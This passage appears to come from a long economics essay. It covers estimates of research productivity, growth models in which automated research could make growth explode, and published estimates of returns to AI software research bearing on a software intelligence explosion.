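Firms may be patenting smaller advances than before. If so, a given increase in a firm's patent stock should come with less sales growth than it used to, but Fort and colleagues find no such weakening. However, an essay in the magazine Asterisk reports that an earlier version of their study found that the average patent's stock-market value had fallen. That measure covers only listed firms and reflects how much a firm can profit from an invention as well as how good the invention is.

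Ando and colleagues argue that inventions now lose their commercial value sooner. If knowledge loses 15% of its value each year, they estimate that the yearly return on a firm's R&D stock, before subtracting that loss, rose from 8.8% in 1977–1991 to 23.5% in 2008–2018. Firms should keep adding research until this return just covers its cost, which includes interest and obsolescence, so a higher return implies a higher cost. They infer that obsolescence rose because interest rates fell, tax treatment became more generous, and they found no other cost that could account for the increase.

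They then estimate obsolescence from how much firms cut research when rivals spend more. It rises from 12% to 32% a year. They suggest that returns after obsolescence may have been stable, but their figures do not fit this well. With each period's estimated obsolescence rate, returns rise from roughly 7% to 51% before obsolescence and from −5% to 19% after it. The obsolescence estimates have standard errors of 6 to 8 percentage points, so they are better evidence that obsolescence rose than of how much it rose.

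A firm's new product may win sales mainly from its rivals, an effect called business stealing. Research can then become more profitable for each firm without adding as much to the economy. Firms increasingly cut research when rivals expand theirs, which is some evidence for this. Ando and colleagues also calculate TFP from revenue, so a firm that gains the power to charge more can look more productive even if its products haven't improved.

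A product that makes its rival obsolete may still be better, and users keep that improvement. Obsolescence is therefore a larger loss to firms than to the economy. It explains slow aggregate growth only if research has shifted from larger advances to replacing products with slightly better versions. Ando and colleagues suggest that this shift has occurred but do not measure it directly.

**Slower spread of ideas.** If firms learn less from one another, growth will fall even when their own inventions remain just as useful to them. Fort and colleagues suggest this as one cause of the decline in unexplained growth. The *Asterisk* essay cites a model by Akcigit and Ates in which slower catch-up by lagging firms accounts for almost all of a broader decline in business dynamism, which includes fewer new firms and more concentrated markets. But the essay also notes that firms can fall behind for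 reasons other than a failure to learn. Fort and colleagues do not measure the flow of ideas between firms and call for a study of it.

Aggregate productivity also grows through reallocation, when the best firms gain market share. The essay describes research by Decker and colleagues in which the average American firm's productivity grew as fast as before, but less productive firms gained share from more productive ones. Fort and colleagues' data are consistent with this. Patenting firms' sales grew faster than other firms' for most of 1987–2002, but that advantage then disappeared, and by the 2010s their sales were growing more slowly than other firms'. Measurement may explain part of the change, because the data cover sales by only American establishments and many patenting firms now manufacture abroad.

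The evidence for weaker reallocation and greater rivalry is more direct than the evidence for a slower spread of ideas. None of these studies calculates how much of the aggregate decline in research productivity each explanation accounts for.

### What this means for r

If part of the loss occurs after researchers have found an idea, the aggregate ratio understates how productive research itself is. Suppose effort grows by 4% a year and new ideas raise TFP by 1.5% a year, but worsening allocation subtracts 0.5 percentage points. Measured TFP then grows by 1.0% a year, so the quick estimate of r is 0.25, compared with 0.375 if allocation had not worsened.

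The right r for a forecast depends on how the loss occurs. If allocation would subtract the same 0.5 points regardless of how much research is done, r should be 0.375, and doubling research effort eventually raises TFP by 30%. But if a third of each idea's benefit fails to reach the wider economy, additional ideas will also lose a third of their benefit. In that case r should be 0.25, and doubling effort eventually raises TFP by only 19%.

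Fort and colleagues' results do not settle which case applies. Firms' own patents remain as closely linked to their growth as before, which favours the higher value. But Fort and colleagues suspect that other firms now benefit less from those patents. If so, the economy gains less from each additional idea, and the lower value is more accurate.

In Bloom and colleagues' national data, research productivity fell by 5.1% a year, and slower TFP growth accounts for only 0.8 points of that. Even if the whole slowdown in TFP growth had nothing to do with research, β would be about 2.6 instead of 3.1, and r would rise only from 0.32 to 0.38.

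A larger correction would require ideas to have added ever more to growth while other factors subtracted ever more. If research productivity had stayed constant since the 1930s, ideas would have been adding about 42% a year by the 2000s, and other factors would have had to cancel nearly all of it. Problems in turning ideas into growth may therefore justify a somewhat higher r, but they do not justify Romer's assumption that φ is 1.

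The aggregate r remains the best guide for a forecast that assumes markets and institutions will keep changing as they have in the past, because it already includes these losses. A forecaster who expects allocation to stop worsening should add back the growth that the worsening was subtracting. In the example, TFP growth would return to 1.5% a year without any extra research.

The distinction also affects how much an economy would gain from a sudden increase in research. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, an article from the Economic Innovation Group, where Goldschlag works, argues that using AI as an army of researchers makes sense if low gains per researcher are the main constraint on growth. If the constraint is instead that firms cannot learn from one another's inventions or that innovative firms cannot expand, it would hold back many of the additional ideas too.

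## Working out when automated research makes growth explode

Computers and other capital are accumulable inputs, meaning that an economy can add to them by investing part of its output. If machines did the research, better technology would raise output, the extra output would pay for more machines, and those machines would improve technology further. Growth explodes if each round of this loop improves technology more than the one before.

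People were once closer to being an accumulable input, because extra food allowed more children to survive. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the theory, Trammell and Korinek (2023) cite a model by Michael Kremer in which population grows in proportion to output. The model explains why population growth kept speeding up over a million years. Higher incomes no longer lead to larger families in rich countries, so this feedback loop no longer operates there.

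Whether a loop through machines would be strong enough depends on r and on two shares:

- α is capital's share in producing goods. With the workforce fixed, 1% more capital raises output by α%. It is about one third today.
- a is capital's share in research. With the number of researchers fixed, 1% more capital raises research effort by a%.

The table gives the condition for explosive growth under each arrangement, with TFP measured as Hicks-neutral technology. It also shows whether the r of 0.32 from Bloom and colleagues' American data meets each condition.

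| Who does the research | Who makes the goods | Growth explodes if | Does r = 0.32 pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Capital and people | Never | – |
| Capital | Capital and a fixed workforce | r > 1 − α | No at α = 1/3, yes at α = 0.7 |
| Capital with a share of a, and people | Capital and a fixed workforce | a·r > 1 − α | No at α = 1/3; at α = 0.7 only if a is above 0.94 |
| Capital, at least in part | Capital alone | r > 0 | Yes |
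| AI software on fixed hardware | Makes no difference | r for software > 1 | 0.32 does not apply to software |

When people do all the research, the growth rate of technology settles at r times the growth rate of the number of researchers. If r is 0.32 and the number of researchers grows by 1% a year, technology grows by 0.32% a year.

### Capital does the research

Suppose machines do all the research, while a fixed workforce still helps to make goods. Output is Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α), where K is capital and L is the workforce. The threshold follows in five steps, much as Trammell and Korinek derive it:

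1. If the economy invests a constant share of its output, capital eventually grows about as fast as output, so K is proportional to A·K^α.
2. Solving for K shows that it is proportional to A^(1/(1−α)).
3. Research effort is proportional to K, so the law of motion, g_A = θ·A^(−β)·I^λ, makes the growth rate of technology proportional to A^(λ/(1−α) − β).
4. The growth rate therefore rises as technology advances if λ/(1−α) is greater than β.
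5. Dividing by β and multiplying by 1 − α gives r > 1 − α.

With α at one third, the threshold is 0.67, and an r of 0.32 is less than half of that. A 1% improvement in technology eventually raises the capital stock, and with it research effort, by 1.5%. That extra effort eventually raises technology by another 0.48%. The next round adds 0.23%, and later rounds add less and less, so the total improvement levels off at about 1.9%.

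If machines also took over enough tasks in goods production to lift α to 0.7, the threshold would fall to 0.30. A 1% improvement in technology would then raise capital by 3.3% and technology by a further 1.07%, so each round would be slightly larger than the last. An r of 0.32 passes the threshold only if α exceeds 0.68, about twice its present level.

Other estimates of r lead to quite different results. With an r of 0.22, roughly the lowest value from counting researchers in all the leading economies, growth explodes only if α is above 0.78. With the illustrative r of 1.07 for American headcounts adjusted for talent, today's α is already high enough.

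Passing the threshold is a poor guide to how soon growth becomes fast. If the growth rate of technology is proportional to A^x, with x positive, and starts at g, technology becomes infinite in the equations after 1/(x·g) years, which economists call a singularity. Here x is λ·(1/(1−α) − 1/r). With r = 0.32, λ = 1 and initial technology growth of 1% a year, the time to the singularity is as follows.

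| α | x | Years to the singularity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 480 |
| 0.8 | 1.9 | 53 |
| 0.9 | 6.9 | 15 |

These are minimum times, because the calculation assumes that capital keeps up with output however fast output grows. Halving λ doubles them. An economy that barely meets the condition for explosive growth would therefore look almost the same for centuries as one that barely misses it.

### Capital does part of the research

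If people still do some of the research, effort is K^a·S^(1−a), where S is a fixed number of researchers. Capital then enters the law of motion with the exponent a·λ instead of λ, and the same steps give the condition a·r > 1 − α for explosive growth. In their 2019 book chapter *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones interpret α and a as the fractions of tasks that machines perform. On that reading, growth can explode even while people still do some of the tasks in both goods production and research.

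Research already uses capital. If capital's share in research is one third, as in goods production, r would have to exceed 2 for growth to explode. The next table shows the share of research that capital would have to do if r is 0.32.

| α | Smallest a for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| 1/3 | Impossible |
| 0.7 | 0.94 |
| 0.8 | 0.63 |
| 0.9 | 0.31 |
| 0.95 | 0.16 |

Automating goods production and automating research can therefore partly substitute for each other, but with an r this low, automating research alone cannot make growth explode.

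The condition is correct, although Aghion and colleagues first published it with a faulty proof. Philip Trammell found the error and supplied a valid proof. *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (Jones 2026) contains a shorter one produced by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro.

### Capital makes all the goods

When machines can do all the work of making goods, including more machines, α is 1 and the threshold is zero. Output is then A·K. If the economy invests a fraction s of output and a fraction δ of capital wears out each year, capital grows at the rate s·A − δ. Suppose a unit of capital produces half a unit of output a year, the economy invests 20% of output, and 5% of capital wears out each year. Capital then grows by 5% a year. After technology doubles, capital grows by 15% a year.

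Growth accelerates in this case even if people still do all the research, since any steady advance in A keeps raising the growth rate. Aghion and colleagues distinguish this from a singularity, because growth remains finite at every date. If capital also does some of the research, the equations produce a singularity for any positive r.

Land and other natural resources, whose share of income Trammell and Korinek put at less than 5%, would keep α slightly below 1. If α can rise only to 0.95, an r of 0.32 is still enough for explosive growth as long as capital's share in research is above 0.16. Trammell and Korinek also consider a case in which machines cannot easily replace scarce resources. Growth then accelerates at first, but it eventually depends on how fast research can raise the output from each unit of resources, and it slows if r is below 1.

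### Better software on fixed hardware

The number of AI researchers could also grow without new machines, if better software let the same computers run more of them. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, sets out the calculation. If A is the efficiency of AI software and C is the fixed amount of computing power, the number of AI researchers is C·A. Substituting this into the law of motion makes the growth rate of A proportional to A^(λ−β), so software progress accelerates if λ exceeds β, that is, if r is above 1.

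The threshold is higher than 1 − α because this loop does not pass through capital. When AI researchers are machines that the economy has to buy, a 1% rise in TFP eventually pays for 1.5% more of them at today's α. A 1% rise in software efficiency provides only 1% more. But the relevant r is the one for software, which economists have to estimate separately. (The essay itself uses the letter r for 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 whenever λ/β is.)

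### Converting the threshold for labour-augmenting technology

The threshold of 1 − α applies when technology is Hicks-neutral. If technology multiplies labour alone, output is K^α·(A·L)^(1−α), and capital eventually grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of technology is then proportional to A^(λ−β), and the threshold is 1.

The two thresholds are the same condition in different units. Hicks-neutral technology equals labour-augmenting technology raised to the power 1 − α, so

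r (Hicks-neutral) = (1 − α)·r (labour-augmenting)

With α at one third, dividing an r of 0.32 by 1 − α gives 0.48. The threshold for explosive growth is 0.67 for the first figure and 1 for the second, so each is 48% of its threshold. Comparing 0.32 with 1 would overstate how far the economy is from explosive growth, and comparing 0.48 with 0.67 would understate it.

Jones's 2026 note covers both versions. If output depends on A^σ, growth explodes when

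σ/(1−α) × a·r > 1

where σ is 1 for Hicks-neutral technology and 1 − α for labour-augmenting technology. The left side measures how much of an improvement returns after one trip around the loop. The note uses β for the exponent on capital in research, which is a·λ here.

Once automation changes α, however, the two versions give different answers. If ideas keep improving the whole of production, r stays at 0.32 and passes the threshold when α reaches 0.7. If ideas improve only labour, r stays at 0.48, the threshold stays at 1, and growth does not explode however close α comes to 1. This is because ideas that help only workers matter less to output as machines take over more of production.

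The data that give an r of 0.32 cannot show which version will hold, because α was fairly stable while economists collected them. Trammell and Korinek expect inventors to turn to improving machines once labour no longer limits production, because that is where the profit would be. This favours the version in which an r of 0.32 is high enough for growth to explode, but it is a prediction about incentives, and an r estimated from past research may not apply to research with a different aim.

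### Tasks that stay human

The thresholds for partial automation assume a Cobb-Douglas production function, which has constant exponents and an elasticity of substitution between inputs, ε, of 1. In such a function, enough capital can always make up for a shortage of people. Aghion and colleagues think a value below 1 is more natural for research. If ε were above 1, abundant capital could replace researchers altogether, and growth would tend to explode without any new automation.

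When ε is below 1, the scarcest input limits the result. Suppose machines take over a fraction b of research tasks and automation then stops. As capital grows, research effort approaches a ceiling of

S·(1−b)^(−1/(1−ε))

where S is the number of human researchers. If machines do 90% of the tasks, the ceiling is 100 times the effort of the same people without machines when ε is 0.5. When ε is close to zero, it is only 10 times that effort. With r at 0.32, a hundredfold rise in effort eventually makes technology 4.4 times as advanced as it would have been, and a tenfold rise makes it 2.1 times as advanced. In both cases growth then returns to its old rate.

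Continuing automation can raise growth for longer. If machines take over a constant fraction q of the remaining human tasks each year, the same researchers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. Effective effort then grows q/(1−ε) a year faster than the number of researchers. With ε at 0.5 and q at 0.25%, that adds 0.5 percentage points. If the number of researchers grows by 1% a year, technology growth rises from 0.32% to 0.48% but does not keep rising.

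Faster automation raises growth only while capital is plentiful. Aghion and colleagues note that capital will outgrow effective researchers if φ is positive. With φ at about −2, as the American data imply when λ is 1, each advance makes the next one so much harder that output and capital grow slowly. If automation outpaces capital growth, there are too few machines for the tasks they can do, and growth is no faster than if capital did all the research.

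Aghion and colleagues also describe two limits that would remain even if no task needed a person. One is fishing out, since a more capable researcher still has to search among the same undiscovered ideas, and the other is physical laws. Computers became about 100 billion times faster between the 1940s and 2016, while power plants improved only modestly and have a theoretical limit on their efficiency. Economic growth did not accelerate over that period. If faster computing could easily replace other inputs, such a large improvement should have had a larger effect, so this is some evidence that ε is below 1. It is weaker evidence about AI, which may be able to do tasks that earlier computers could not do at any speed.

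### Why automating research alone may not be enough

Trammell and Korinek find that automating goods production would raise growth dramatically under almost any standard assumptions, but that automating research alone might not. Their model uses labour-augmenting technology, so the threshold for explosive growth is an r of 1. They compare this with an r of about one third from Bloom and colleagues. In the units their model uses, that estimate becomes 0.48, which is still below the threshold.

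Automated research would still raise economic growth if the population were growing. Each extra worker adds to output, part of that output becomes machines, and the machines do research. In the long run, labour-augmenting technology grows at r/(1−r) times the rate of population growth, compared with r times when people do the research. With population growth of 1% a year and r at 0.48, it would grow by 0.92% a year instead of 0.48%.

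The transition could be much faster than that. Trammell and Korinek use an estimate of the human brain's computing power and data on Nvidia's AI chips to calculate how many virtual researchers could be run. If AI software were as capable and efficient as a brain, the chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The stock of chips had been doubling about every ten months. If it kept doing so for five more years and every chip did research, total research effort would reach about 65 times the human level. With r at 0.32 for TFP, a permanent rise of that size would eventually multiply technology by 3.8, even without a growth explosion. A burst of research on this scale might also lead to machines that can do all the work in goods production, which would lower the threshold to nearly zero. Trammell and Korinek consider this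 a likely way for a temporary acceleration to become permanent.

They also consider theories in which the r test does not apply at all:

- **Research that cannot go faster.** If experiments have to follow one another in sequence, adding researchers raises growth only up to some maximum rate. This corresponds to λ and β both being close to zero, which is hard to rule out because aggregate data mainly reveal their ratio. Automation would then bring growth up to the maximum sooner, and growth would stay there unless better technology also made the experiments quicker.
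- **Inventions that soon lose their value.** In Schumpeterian theory, firms pay for research because a new product earns profits until a better one replaces it. If inventions came ever faster, those profits would last for ever less time, and firms would stop paying for more research. In one of Aghion and colleagues' models, partly automating research even reduces growth.

Government funding or prizes could weaken the second limit, since they do not depend on a long period of profits, but they would not affect the first. Trammell and Korinek also discuss why AI researchers might have a higher r than human researchers, which would make the threshold easier to reach.

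### Research sectors that help one another

The analysis so far assumes one kind of technology and one r. But AI progress depends on research into both chips and software, and an advance in either makes more AI researchers available to both. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), an NBER working paper, models the economy as a network of such sectors. It identifies a technological loop, in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas.

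Suppose chips and software each have an r of 0.6 and AI does all the research in both. The number of AI researchers is proportional to chip quality times software efficiency. Neither field could sustain an explosion by itself, since each has an r below 1. But 1% more AI researchers eventually makes chips 0.6% better and software 0.6% more efficient, which gives 1.2% more AI researchers. The two fields together could therefore sustain an explosion, because the sum of their r values is above 1.

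For a larger network, economists can put the effects of each sector on the others in a matrix. Growth explodes if the matrix's largest eigenvalue exceeds 1. This eigenvalue is the factor by which each round of feedback multiplies improvements, once the mix of improvements across sectors has settled.

In a simplified example of the network, AI does 20% of the tasks in every sector that people used to do, and all functions are Cobb-Douglas. The economy spends a constant share of output on chips for AI. Labour's share of income is two-thirds, and r is 5 for chips (the figure for transistors), 1 for software (an assumption) and 0.32 for everything else.

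| Eventual rise in | After 1% better chips | After 1% better software | After 1% more output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip quality | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Software efficiency | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Output | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The columns are identical because each of the three changes provides 1% more AI workers. When the columns are identical, the largest eigenvalue is the sum of any one column. That sum is 1.5 here, so growth explodes. If AI did only 10% of the tasks, every entry would halve and the eigenvalue would be 0.75. The tipping point, where the eigenvalue equals 1, is about 13% of tasks.

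Davidson and colleagues also arrive at 13% when AI automates every sector equally, as they explain in a column that World Commerce Review reprinted. Their condition needs three kinds of information:

- Labour's share of income comes from present-day data.
- The returns to research come from Bloom and colleagues and from a 2024 study of language-model algorithms by Ho and colleagues.
- The share of tasks that AI performs in each sector is an assumption, which they vary.

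They find that automating a task in chip research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in goods production (five times as much in the simplified network). The effects also grow sharply near the threshold. Automating 8% of tasks doubles the long-run growth rate, and automating another 5% makes growth explosive.

### What produces a singularity within six years

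In Davidson and colleagues' best-known simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, and the economy reaches a singularity within six years. In the simplified network, the same pattern of automation gives an eigenvalue of 1.32, of which software contributes 1, chips 0.25 and output 0.07. Software alone would need an r above 1 for growth to explode, but an r above 0.68 is enough when AI also does 5% of the tasks in other sectors.

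The short timescale comes mainly from how fast AI is already improving. The column reports that the stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, and that the computation needed to train a model to a given level has fallen by about two-thirds a year since 2012. Efficiency has therefore roughly tripled each year, a continuous growth rate of 110%. With α at 0.7 and technology growing by 1% a year, a singularity would take 480 years. Raising that growth rate to 110% shortens the time to a little over four years.

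The feedback is strong in large part because chip research has high returns. If r for chips were 1 instead of 5, the simplified network's tipping point would rise from 13% of tasks to 29%. In their appendix, Bloom and colleagues also measure progress by the semiconductor industry's TFP instead of transistor counts, which gives a β of about 0.3, an r of 3.3 and a tipping point of 17%. Transistor counts are more suitable here than for measuring the whole economy's technology, because the number of AI workers depends on the amount of computation. But both estimates of r are probably too high, because they leave out research in other fields.

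The most important assumption is that human tasks never become bottlenecks. Davidson and colleagues use Cobb-Douglas functions for the 13% threshold and the six-year simulation, and acknowledge that this rules out the bottlenecks that Aghion and colleagues describe. With ε below 1, a growing stock of AI workers would add less and less because the remaining human tasks would limit progress. Automating a fixed 5% or 13% of tasks could not then produce an explosion. Davidson and colleagues show that growth can still explode in this case if AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough, so the result depends on the speed of automation as well as on r.

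Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti have modelled how much delay such bottlenecks could cause. According to a summary by Markus' Academy, a Princeton webinar series, AI may eventually produce explosive growth in their model, but about 75 years later because some tasks improve slowly. The gap between six years and 75 comes largely from assumptions about bottlenecks, and estimates of r provide no evidence about them.

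*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* makes a different objection, which applies even when r is well above the threshold. The equations treat feedback as continuous, but a real improvement requires steps such as designing, training and testing a new model. If each round took at least a month, there could be at most twelve in a year, and their gains could not add up to infinity by any fixed date, however large each one was. A singularity requires the time per round to shrink towards zero. Without that, AI progress could still be faster than exponential, with each month's percentage gain larger than the last.

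## Estimating the same returns for AI software research

A software intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress from better software alone, with computing hardware and human staff fixed. It requires an r above 1 for AI software research. Here A is the efficiency of AI software, usually measured as the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If a new training method reaches the same test score with half the computing power, A has doubled.

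American TFP rose about 2.5-fold between 1948 and 2014. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that AI software efficiency now grows by the same factor every year. Growth this fast is easier to handle in log points, the natural logarithm of the yearly factor. A 2.5-fold gain is 0.92 log points.

The records are short, often a decade or less, but fast progress partly makes up for this. When a technology is off its balanced growth path, the gap closes at a rate of roughly β·g_A a year. For American TFP, with β at about 3.1, half the gap closes in about 16 years. For software with a β near 1 and growth of 0.92 a year, this would take less than a year, so a ratio of two growth rates can be informative even over a short period.

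A larger difficulty is that the estimates lie close to the threshold. If AI does all the research and λ is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, which is 4% less time if r is 1.07 and 13% more if r is 0.85. Measurement errors that would hardly matter for the whole economy can therefore change whether the estimates imply that software progress speeds up or slows down.

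### Published estimates

The most detailed data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program that Erdil and colleagues follow from 2013 to 2024. They convert each gain in its rating into the extra computing that would have produced the same gain, so about 99 rating points count as one doubling of A. They measure effort by the number of tests completed each day on the platform where developers try out changes.

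Maximum likelihood gives a λ of 0.39, a β of 0.48 and an r of 0.83. The standard error of r is 0.15, which puts the estimate only 1.2 standard errors below 1. The estimates of λ and β are much more precise than those for American TFP because chess effort and efficiency did not rise in step. When Erdil and colleagues fitted the model to the first 80% of the data, including effort made the remaining data about 16 times as probable.

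Dividing the growth rates would have given a very different answer, an r of 2.4, because efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%. In the fitted model, testing that grows at 23% a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19%, so most of the observed growth was temporary or due to luck. Part of it came from a single jump in 2020, when developers added a small neural network to judge positions.

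For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had little data beyond an average rate of progress. They combined it with a vague prior and measured effort by the number of people publishing papers in each field. The third column below shows the growth in that number that their figures imply.

| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Growth of effort, log points a year | Median r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
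| Computer vision | 9 months | 0.64 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 11 months | 0.46 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic problems) | 2 years | 0.08 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 0.07 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

SAT solvers have the highest r because the number of authors barely grew, even though the solvers improved much more slowly than vision software. The solvers' rate of progress is partly a guess, because Erdil and colleagues based it on a finding that better algorithms had helped at least as much as better hardware, and assumed that hardware doubled in efficiency every two years.

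Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), an essay by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, starts from these results and adds a rough value of 4 for algorithms in general. Eth and Davidson get the 4 by dividing a median efficiency gain of 28% a year by growth of about 7% in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. They then adjust for progress missing from the data. Counting better ways of adapting and prompting a trained model, among other gains, might double their estimate of r, and counting entirely new abilities might double it again.

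Their best guess of 1 to 4 is therefore partly a judgement about unmeasured progress. They lower it to between 0.5 and 2 for fixed hardware, because researchers in the historical data had more and more computing power for their experiments. The lower range applies to a software intelligence explosion.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) use a central value of 1.2 for these returns, based on computer vision. They combine it with assumptions about the initial speed-up from automated researchers, the duplication of work among them, and how far software is from its physical limits. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimate 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models, but consider the available measures of inputs and outputs very imperfect.

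| Source | Field | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Forethought | AI software in general | – | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Leading AI companies | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1, and that interval does not account for the possibility that the data measure the wrong thing. The agreement among the vision estimates is weak evidence about AI research in general, because all of them come from the same field.

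### Tadepalli's two conditions

In the usual model, research effort is a single quantity, so enough copies of a weak AI system can replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible and divides AI research into tasks. Better software then raises both efficiency, which is the research output from each unit of computing on tasks that AI can already do, and capability, which is the share of tasks that AI can do at all.

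A software intelligence explosion requires both of these returns to exceed 1:

- Efficiency returns = growth of efficiency / growth of research effort
- Capability returns = rate at which the human-only share of tasks shrinks / ((1 − ε) × growth of research effort)

As before, ε is the elasticity of substitution, here between research tasks, and Tadepalli assumes it is below 1. If only efficiency improves, AI labour becomes abundant, but the tasks that still require humans limit research. AI can do more kinds of work if only capability improves, but the same computing power is then spread across all of them. The lower of the two returns determines whether progress eventually accelerates.

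The first condition uses the same ratio of growth rates as before. Efficiency grows by 0.92 log points a year and staff at leading AI companies by 0.86, so efficiency returns are 0.92/0.86 = 1.07.

Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability from the length of tasks that AI can complete:

1. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task takes a skilled person when an AI system has a 50% chance of completing it. This time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, or 1.93 log points a year.
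2. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software and the rest to larger amounts of training computing. The software part is 0.89.
3. The distribution of task lengths implies that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human-only work. This multiplies the rate by 1.31, to 1.16, so the human-only share falls by about 69% a year.
4. With ε at 0.61, dividing by (1 − 0.61) × 0.86 gives about 3.5. Tadepalli reports 3.45.

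This estimate looks well above 1, but its inputs are poorly supported. The task-distribution figure of 1.31 comes from only 15 tasks, each of which took people more than four hours. It falls to 0.52 if Tadepalli includes every task longer than one hour. No one has estimated ε for AI and human researchers, and the value of 0.61 comes from a model of AI automation in the economy. Either using 0.52 or setting ε to zero would lower capability returns to about 1.4, and doing both would lower them to 0.53.

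To combine these uncertainties, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with randomly drawn inputs. In 56% of them, efficiency returns exceeded 1, and in 85%, capability returns did. Both exceeded 1 in 49% of the simulations, and only capability returns did in another 37%. Knowing the growth of efficiency exactly would remove 45% of the variance in whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for the other five inputs together.

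The 49% is the share of draws from distributions that Tadepalli chose to reflect published evidence, and Tadepalli says it is not the probability of a software intelligence explosion. The model leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments. It also assumes that people always do some of the tasks, so it cannot describe fully automated research.

The simulations also understate the disagreement about efficiency. Their 95% range for efficiency growth is 0.42 to 2.02 log points a year, or about 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold. Some published estimates are below this range and others are above it.

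### How fast AI software improves

Tadepalli's 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates:

| What the estimate measures | Log points a year | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running open language models at a fixed score on a science test, after removing hardware gains | 1.17 | 1/2 |
| Computing needed to train a language model to a fixed performance, 2012–2023 | 0.99 | 1/6 |
| Computing needed to reach a fixed performance in image classification | 0.92 | 1/6 |
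| Gains in training language models that do not depend on scale, 2012–2023 | 0.09 | 1/6 |

The estimate from running costs gets the most weight because these costs determine how many AI researchers a fixed stock of computers can support. The other three estimates concern training. But the running-cost estimate covers few models and less than two years, and it needs large corrections. Raw prices for a fixed level of performance fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, partly because of cheaper hardware and changes in pricing. Companies also spent more on training to make models cheaper to run.

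The very low fourth estimate comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older language model designs with and without particular innovations and extrapolated the results to the largest training runs. Changes that save proportionally more computing as training runs get larger accounted for all but a factor of 2.6 of the total gain of about 6,900-fold, so a laboratory that never enlarged its training runs would have gained much less.

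*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains why this matters when computing is fixed. In an extreme case, capability equals min(A, T)·T, where T is training computing. Better algorithms (higher A) raise capability only until A reaches T, after which the laboratory needs more computers to improve it further. A high rate of efficiency growth measured while T was rising would then be a poor guide to progress with T fixed.

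They also offer a more optimistic explanation. Researchers may have developed algorithms for large training runs because they expected computing to keep growing. If it stopped growing, they could look for methods that work well at a fixed scale. Historical data cannot show how well that search would go, because leading companies have never had to rely on it.

Other estimates are higher than Tadepalli's average. Cunningham and colleagues list yearly gains of 3-fold for the main stage of training, and 3.5-fold or 10-fold with all stages of development included. The 10-fold figure comes from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026. For the main stage of training, Cunningham and colleagues also cite yearly gains of 1.5-fold at small scale and 2.5-fold at the scale of leading models. The training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had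 fallen 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

Progress since 2024 is especially hard to measure because, according to Cunningham and colleagues, estimates of the computing used to train newer models are uncertain. Outsiders usually infer software progress from the improvement that extra computing does not explain, much as economists calculate TFP. If they overestimate the growth of computing, they underestimate the growth of software efficiency and therefore r, and vice versa.

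### Counting staff and computing

The denominator of 0.86 comes from the total number of employees at leading AI companies, which includes people who do no research and excludes the rest of the AI sector. The number of research and engineering staff across the whole sector grows by only about 23% a year, or 0.21 log points. Dividing 0.92 by 0.21 gives an r of 4.4. Leading companies use ideas from the rest of the sector, so choosing between the two groups is like choosing whether to count only American researchers or those of several countries.

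AI research also uses large amounts of computing for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues combine staff and computing with a rule that weights the growth of each input by its share of research spending:

g_I = Σ (share of spending × growth rate of the input)

The rule follows from cost minimisation in three steps:

1. A company that wants the most research for its money buys each input until an extra dollar on any of them adds the same amount of research effort.
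2. If doubling every input doubles effort, 1% more of one input then raises effort by that input's share of spending. An input with a one-third share adds 0.33%.
3. Adding up these contributions gives the growth of total effort.

Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model and that the stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year, or 1.19 log points. If computing accounts for the other two-thirds and research computing grows as fast as the total stock, effort grows by

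⅓ × 0.86 + ⅔ × 1.19 = 1.08

log points a year. Efficiency returns fall from 1.07 to 0.92/1.08 = 0.85. With effort growth fixed at 1.08 in Tadepalli's simulations, efficiency returns would exceed 1 in only about a third of draws, down from 56%.

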